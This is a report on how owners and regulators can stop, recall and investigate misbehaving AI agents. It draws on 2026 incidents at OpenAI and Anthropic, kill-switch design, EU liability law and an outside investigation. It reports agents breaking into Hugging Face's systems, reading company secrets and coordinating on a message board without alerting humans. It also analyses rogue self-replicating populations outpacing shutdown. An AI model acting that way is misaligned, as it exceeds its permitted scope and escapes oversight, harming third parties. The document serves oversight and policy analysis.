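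An owner who claims that a recall is complete should therefore state where and how staff searched and when they finished. The owner should also keep searching and publish anything found later, as OpenAI did with the last checkpoint.

Staff must also keep the copies stopped. After the package store failed late on 4 July, cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. After the second clean-up, ExploitGym stayed off, and OpenAI decided to approve restarts case by case, even for lower-risk cybersecurity tests, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review.

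### Thirty minutes to decide

On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI's new rule requires them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under this rule, if OpenAI had classed the 12:03 alert on 19 July as severe, it would have led to a pause by 12:33. A pause that worked quickly would have prevented the agents from reading the company's 956 secrets at 14:43.

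The 30 minutes cover only the decision, and detection and stopping take additional time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, so an hour could pass between detection and an order to pause. When the agent contacted an outside chatbot, stopping that single run took two and a half hours from the time a person began the review.

OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests involving a given type of agent or task across the company, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. Axios reports that the company eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the wait for a person to respond, but a faulty monitor could then stop a great deal of work before anyone could object.

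### Why nobody can recall released weights

OpenAI could lock away its research model because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file and run it without contacting the developer. The developer can withdraw the licence and ask people to delete their copies. But if 100,000 people have the file and 99.9% comply, 100 still have it, and any of them could publish it again. A lease in the developer's software doesn't help, because people can run the weights with different software.

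A developer may be unable to switch off every copy of a model even if it never published the weights. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer that licenses a model to a smaller firm, which trains it further and runs it on rented computers. The contract limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch the model off.

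Other people can still withhold much of what a copy needs:

- A cloud company can close the account that rents its computing power.
- A bank can freeze its money.
- A website or supplier can cancel its login.
- An internet provider can disconnect the machine it runs on.

Each of these steps requires someone to recognise the copy or its accounts, and none of them deletes the weights. A copy on a criminal's own computer can run without a cloud account, but without money or logins it would be less able to rent a second computer or do much harm from the one it has.

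*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system of rules and registers based on this principle. Agents would have to register each new copy when they create it, and someone would be legally liable for unregistered copies. According to the paper, this would not prevent people from copying an open model onto outside hardware, but it is meant to reduce what such a copy could obtain. The system could also require registered agents to report any unregistered ones they meet. Relying on such reports looks optimistic after the OpenAI case, in which about 1,200 agents used the message board and none alerted a human.

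### Could anyone shut down a self-sustaining population?

The hardest case is a population of AI copies that pays for or steals its own computing power and replaces the copies it loses. METR analyzed this possibility, known as *rogue replication*, in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, cites METR for the view that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control. The survey argues that shutting down servers would no longer stop a model that could copy itself reliably, and that the copies best at avoiding detection and earning money would gradually replace the others. But models could not yet reliably set up working copies of themselves.

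In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles, but this was soon out of date. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported tests in which models copied themselves, and warned of a population that "no one owns and no one can easily shut down". By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together for days and finding ways around obstacles, though they were still using their owner's computers.

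*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once agents have spread across many organisations, no single party has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere. The paper therefore recommends limits that an owner can set beforehand, such as a maximum number of copies and a cap on their total spending.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable, and that local action might have been enough for the incidents so far. But he said stopping a system worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". In a November 2025 assessment of extreme measures, Vermeer found formidable obstacles to shutting down the internet. He also considered damaging electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, but found that its effect on rogue AI would be very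 uncertain and that it could wreck essential services and start a nuclear war.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligent AI would still be limited by computation and physics, needing chips and electricity for example, and so would not be nearly omnipotent. This is a good reply to the claim that control is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help defenders find the chips that an AI is running on.

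Cutting off the electricity is a difficult way to stop a rogue AI. Colgan and colleagues rank it last of six methods because it is the least precise and the most costly. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so a rogue model could run at smaller and more numerous sites than those that could have produced it. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut might be useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people have located. It would probably fail against a system that can move before people detect it and order the cut.

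The outcome therefore depends on a race. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) expresses it as a simple condition, that a population can persist if it starts copies faster than others take them down. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, add the possibility that a larger population is better at acquiring new machines. In their model, a population of *N* copies changes over each period by an average of

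*N* × (*κp* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the share of copies lost, *p* is the chance that an attempt to add copies succeeds, and *κ* is the number of new copies per existing copy after a success. The population grows if *p* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If 10% of copies disappear each period and a success adds one copy for every two that exist, attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time (0.1/0.5).

When copies work separately, *p* is the same for ten copies as for 10,000, so either both populations grow or both shrink. When they collaborate, *p* rises with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The critical size is then about 463 copies, so a population of 400 would shrink and one of 500 would grow.

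Defenders may not have to find every copy. If a population of 1,000 has a critical size of 463, shutting down 600 copies leaves 400, and those should die out on their own. Removing copies faster also raises the critical size. By the same formula, it would be about 1.7 million if defenders doubled the losses to 20% per period.

The jump from 463 to 1.7 million also shows that the exact numbers are unreliable. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim that any real population is near a threshold. The model favours growth because it assumes that new machines never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for teams of up to 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled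 tests, since a safe result with 16 would not show that 1,000 are safe.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers more direct evidence. METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information from the companies. It judged that the agents could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to find and stop. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to find and stop within months. The companies could silently withdraw from the study and redact information, but METR says it could publish its conclusions without their approval.

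Much of the disagreement is about what counts as shutting a population down. Defenders may not have to remove the last copy if they can keep the population small and without money. Even a simple abandoned program can survive for years, as PlugX did, so complete removal is a very demanding standard. But while a few surviving copies of PlugX do limited harm, a capable AI worm might find a new way to spread from just a few.

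Vermeer's optimism about local shutdowns is justified for agents on a known company's servers. Pessimism is more justified for a small open model spreading through household devices, because removing it could depend on millions of people who don't know they have it. Nobody has yet observed copies of such a model sustaining themselves outside a laboratory. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a worldwide attack by rogue agents, in which attribution emerged as a key need in shaping an international response. Governments that don't know where the agents came from may not know whom to ask for help, or may blame the wrong country.

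### What hasty stopping costs

Stopping machines can hurt the people who depend on them. If Fernhill shuts down its refrigerators completely, a family could lose its food or insulin. Fernhill should be able to stop the ordering program and leave the cooling on. Stopped machines can also get in other people's way, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco.

For this reason, Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch should be a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Companies that use other people's AI also need to prepare. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations must plan for one. Fernhill's plan might need only a list of suppliers' telephone numbers and a few employees who know how to place an order.

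Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent, is greater than the cost of pausing. Suppose a pause costs Fernhill $20,000 and would prevent $2 million of harm. Fernhill should pause if the chance is above 1%, so an alarm justifies a pause even if only one in 27 of the monitor's alarms (about 4%) is real. If the only available switch also stops the refrigerators and raises the cost to $200,000, the chance has to be above 10%, and the same alarm no longer justifies a pause. A more precise switch therefore lets Fernhill act earlier and on weaker evidence.

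However, the owner may not weigh losses that fall on others. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because a company that shuts down its system loses work and may fall behind its competitors. Fernhill would lose orders if it paused its agents for a false alarm, but much of the damage from ignoring a real one may fall on suppliers and customers who had no say.

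## Legal duties and outside investigation

The law can make Fernhill take account of losses that would otherwise fall on its suppliers and customers. It can require the company to keep records and report harm, or make it pay for the damage. Someone outside the company may also have to check whether its account of an incident is true.

### What European law requires an owner to know

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. Fernhill's purchasing agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that sorted job applications would. The duties fall partly on the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and partly on the *deployer*, which uses it.

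A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If logs were kept for only six months, those from the January intrusion would have been deleted shortly before Anthropic discovered it in August.

The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. But the Act doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee. A company could appoint one well-trained supervisor for 1,200 agents, and a regulator would then have to argue that this wasn't effective oversight.

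Providers must report *serious incidents*, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A robot that blocks a ramp for a month might not meet this definition, so its provider might not have to report it.

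The high-risk duties have not started yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the one sorting job applications. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Machines such as Fernhill's robots will come mainly under separate machinery rules, to which the Commission must add AI requirements. A high-risk system already on the market before the duties start for its type is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

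Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025 under Article 55 of the Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control among those risks. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets a five-day deadline for a first report after a company learns of a serious cybersecurity breach.

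The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products such as Fernhill's refrigerators. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must also tell affected users. From 11 December 2027, they will have to keep a list of each product's software components and deal with the product's security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The list is a kind of inventory of what is in the product, but it doesn't count the refrigerators in people's kitchens.

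| Duty to report | Who reports | Applies from | Time allowed after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Provider | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | No undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | September 2026 | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |

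Companies have to report only what they know about, so a company that monitors its machines less will have less to report. The duties to keep logs and assess risks partly correct this. It can also be unclear when a company became aware of a problem. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not. If a company could postpone its reporting deadline by failing to pass warnings up to managers, it would have a reason to keep them ignorant.

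### Harm that nobody intended

If Fernhill's agent orders 9,000 crates of lettuce by mistake, Fernhill will probably have to pay, unless the supplier should have noticed the mistake. Courts generally treat what a company's software does as the company's own act. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

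People who have no contract with the owner usually have to prove *negligence*, meaning that the owner failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while the employee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Fernhill uses the same comparison to decide when to pause its agents, and a court could apply it to a monitor that the company chose not to buy.

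Negligence therefore covers some things the owner didn't know but should have found out. The victim still has to prove negligence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence. The firm adds that each company reviewed that evidence only after an unrelated event drew attention to it. Many courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude much of what a company spends investigating a break-in.

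Under product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A family could sue over a refrigerator that ruined their food, but Hugging Face, as a company, could not use the directive against OpenAI.

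Computer-crime laws usually require intent. In the Morris worm case, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them, so it was no defence that he had misjudged the worm's effects. By contrast, there is no public evidence that any OpenAI employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but criminal law does not treat a program's reasoning as its owner's intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers reckless damage, but only if the person knew that the act was unauthorised.

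An owner can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts. U.S. courts may treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Two employees' general warning to OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring would probably not be enough to meet that standard. A company would face much greater legal risk if it ran the same test again, expecting its agents to break into other people's systems.

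### The case for strict liability

Under *strict liability*, an owner must pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. One argument for it is that victims can rarely see an owner's logs, so they shouldn't have to prove what the owner did wrong. They would still need evidence that the owner's agent caused the harm.

A second argument, which the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1980, is that negligence law affects how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. Suppose one more delivery robot would earn Fernhill $10,000 a year and cause $15,000 of damage to other people, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, Fernhill pays for none of the damage, so it uses the robot. Under strict liability, Fernhill would pay for all of it and lose $5,000 a year, so it doesn't.

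The objection to strict liability is that it can also prevent useful work. If the same robot saves customers $8,000 worth of time that Fernhill can't charge for, its total benefit is $18,000. That is more than the damage, but under strict liability Fernhill would still keep the robot in the depot.

Strict liability may also discourage a careful owner from reporting. Suppose one of Fernhill's agents does $1 million of damage to a supplier, which has a 20% chance of discovering the cause on its own. Under strict liability, reporting the damage costs Fernhill $1 million, while staying silent costs it $200,000 on average. Under negligence, a careful Fernhill could report the damage and owe nothing. The worry is realistic because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July account had not noticed the intrusions. Lawmakers could punish concealment, but with a 20% chance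 of discovery, Fernhill's total bill if caught would have to exceed $5 million to make reporting cheaper than silence.

These arguments favour strict liability more for some activities than for others. Courts in many U.S. states already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Testing how well hundreds of agents can attack computers, with the usual safeguards off, resembles blasting more than ordering lettuce does. The people at risk have no say in the test and gain little directly from it.

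### How authorities responded to the incidents

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission's AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

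On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

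The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, since both incidents happened during tests. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

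*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, argues that the Act's scientific exemption covers only models built and used solely for science, such as one that researchers train to study a particular fault. It would not cover a model that a company uses to improve its products. Pistillo accepts that the line between the two is blurred and that the Act's application to models used only inside a company remains unsettled.

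Other parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and Recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". The testing exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for tests a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an accidental connection to the internet.

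The exemption probably protects some of the models better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face case, is a public model. If it was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI can hardly describe the test as pre-release research. The defence is much stronger for the other 95% or so, which were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell. The incidents also happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duties were already in force.

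If the companies are right, the Act applies least to newly trained models being tested with their safeguards off. Some other laws avoid this gap. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. However, incidents are generally reportable under the California law only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a theft of data and code might not qualify.

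### Guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is for organisations that use agents. It advises them to limit an agent's powers before starting it, make particular people accountable, add technical controls and teach users what the agent can do.

NIST has mostly been collecting evidence for future standards. In January 2026 it asked for advice on agent security, including how to monitor agents and undo their unwanted actions. In February it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative and opened a separate consultation on agent identity.

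| Task | Singapore's framework | NIST's work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | An identity for each agent, linked to whoever is responsible for it | What an agent's identity should contain |
| Watching | Continuous monitoring and logs | How to monitor agents in use |
| Verifying | Tests of agents before and after release | How to measure an agent's security |
| Instructing | Limits on tools, data and permitted procedures | How an agent proves what its owner has authorised |
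| Supervising | Human approval for important actions, and checks that reviewers pay attention | Human approval as one possible security control |
| Stopping | Ways to take a faulty agent offline | How to reverse unwanted actions |

Legal duties and outside investigation help owners least with stopping their agents. Taking one faulty agent offline is much easier than finding every copy, and neither gives an owner a way to test whether a recall is complete. An owner can also follow Singapore's advice on approvals and still have a supervisor who approves nearly everything.

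### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues describe its terms in unusual detail. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to examine more data, bringing the total to six days.

The two later visits made a large difference. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and added the 1,196 transcripts it found. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

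The investigators also tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A check like this makes an owner's promise that it has handed over everything much easier to believe. However, the check relied on a copy of the board that OpenAI supplied, and the investigators could not search the company's infrastructure themselves.

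The agreement set seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. It left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it is little help in deciding whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

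OpenAI had the right to redact the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Those details are relevant to why the agents behaved as they did. The investigators stated publicly that, except where noted, the company had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing.

The Decoder reports that METR had earlier said a full investigation would need outside researchers to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers, and their scope did not include tracing the behaviour to its training.

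### What air-accident investigators can demand

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in, but it could have refused. The law requires an investigation after a serious air accident in the EU, whether or not the airline wants one.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Air-accident investigators in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | OpenAI's agreement | Law |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions and 18 days | The investigators decide |
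| Physical and digital evidence | Data that OpenAI supplied | Immediate access to the wreckage, flight recorders and company records |
| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Power to call witnesses and require information |
| Time | Six days on site | A report within a year if possible, longer if necessary |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The investigating authority publishes the report |

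Air-accident investigators depend on companies too, because manufacturers understand their own engines best. Their advantage is that they can demand evidence and decide for themselves when they have enough. Rules also require airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash. No comparable standard requires an AI company to protect its agents' transcripts from tampering by the agents themselves.

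Someone investigating an AI incident could have one advantage over air crash investigators, who can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft and crew. Researchers can put a stored model back in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. To do this, they need the model's weights and a secure place to run them.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now lets the European Commission require at least the access that employees have to a general-purpose model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would show what the Commission's evaluators are examining. Whether these powers reach an unreleased research model may depend on the same dispute over the research exemption.

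The Commission would also need qualified investigators. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The office can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous year. METR has run pilot projects with several of the largest developers, so the most experienced investigators may be harder to approve.

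A larger difference is the purpose of the inquiry. Air-accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and don't assign blame, and U.S. law bars the use of their official reports in lawsuits for damages. Pilots and engineers can therefore admit mistakes with less fear. The Commission is considering whether to fine the companies it questions, which gives their staff a reason to say as little as possible. A separate investigating body could offer AI companies' employees similar protection, while courts and regulators decided from other evidence who should pay.
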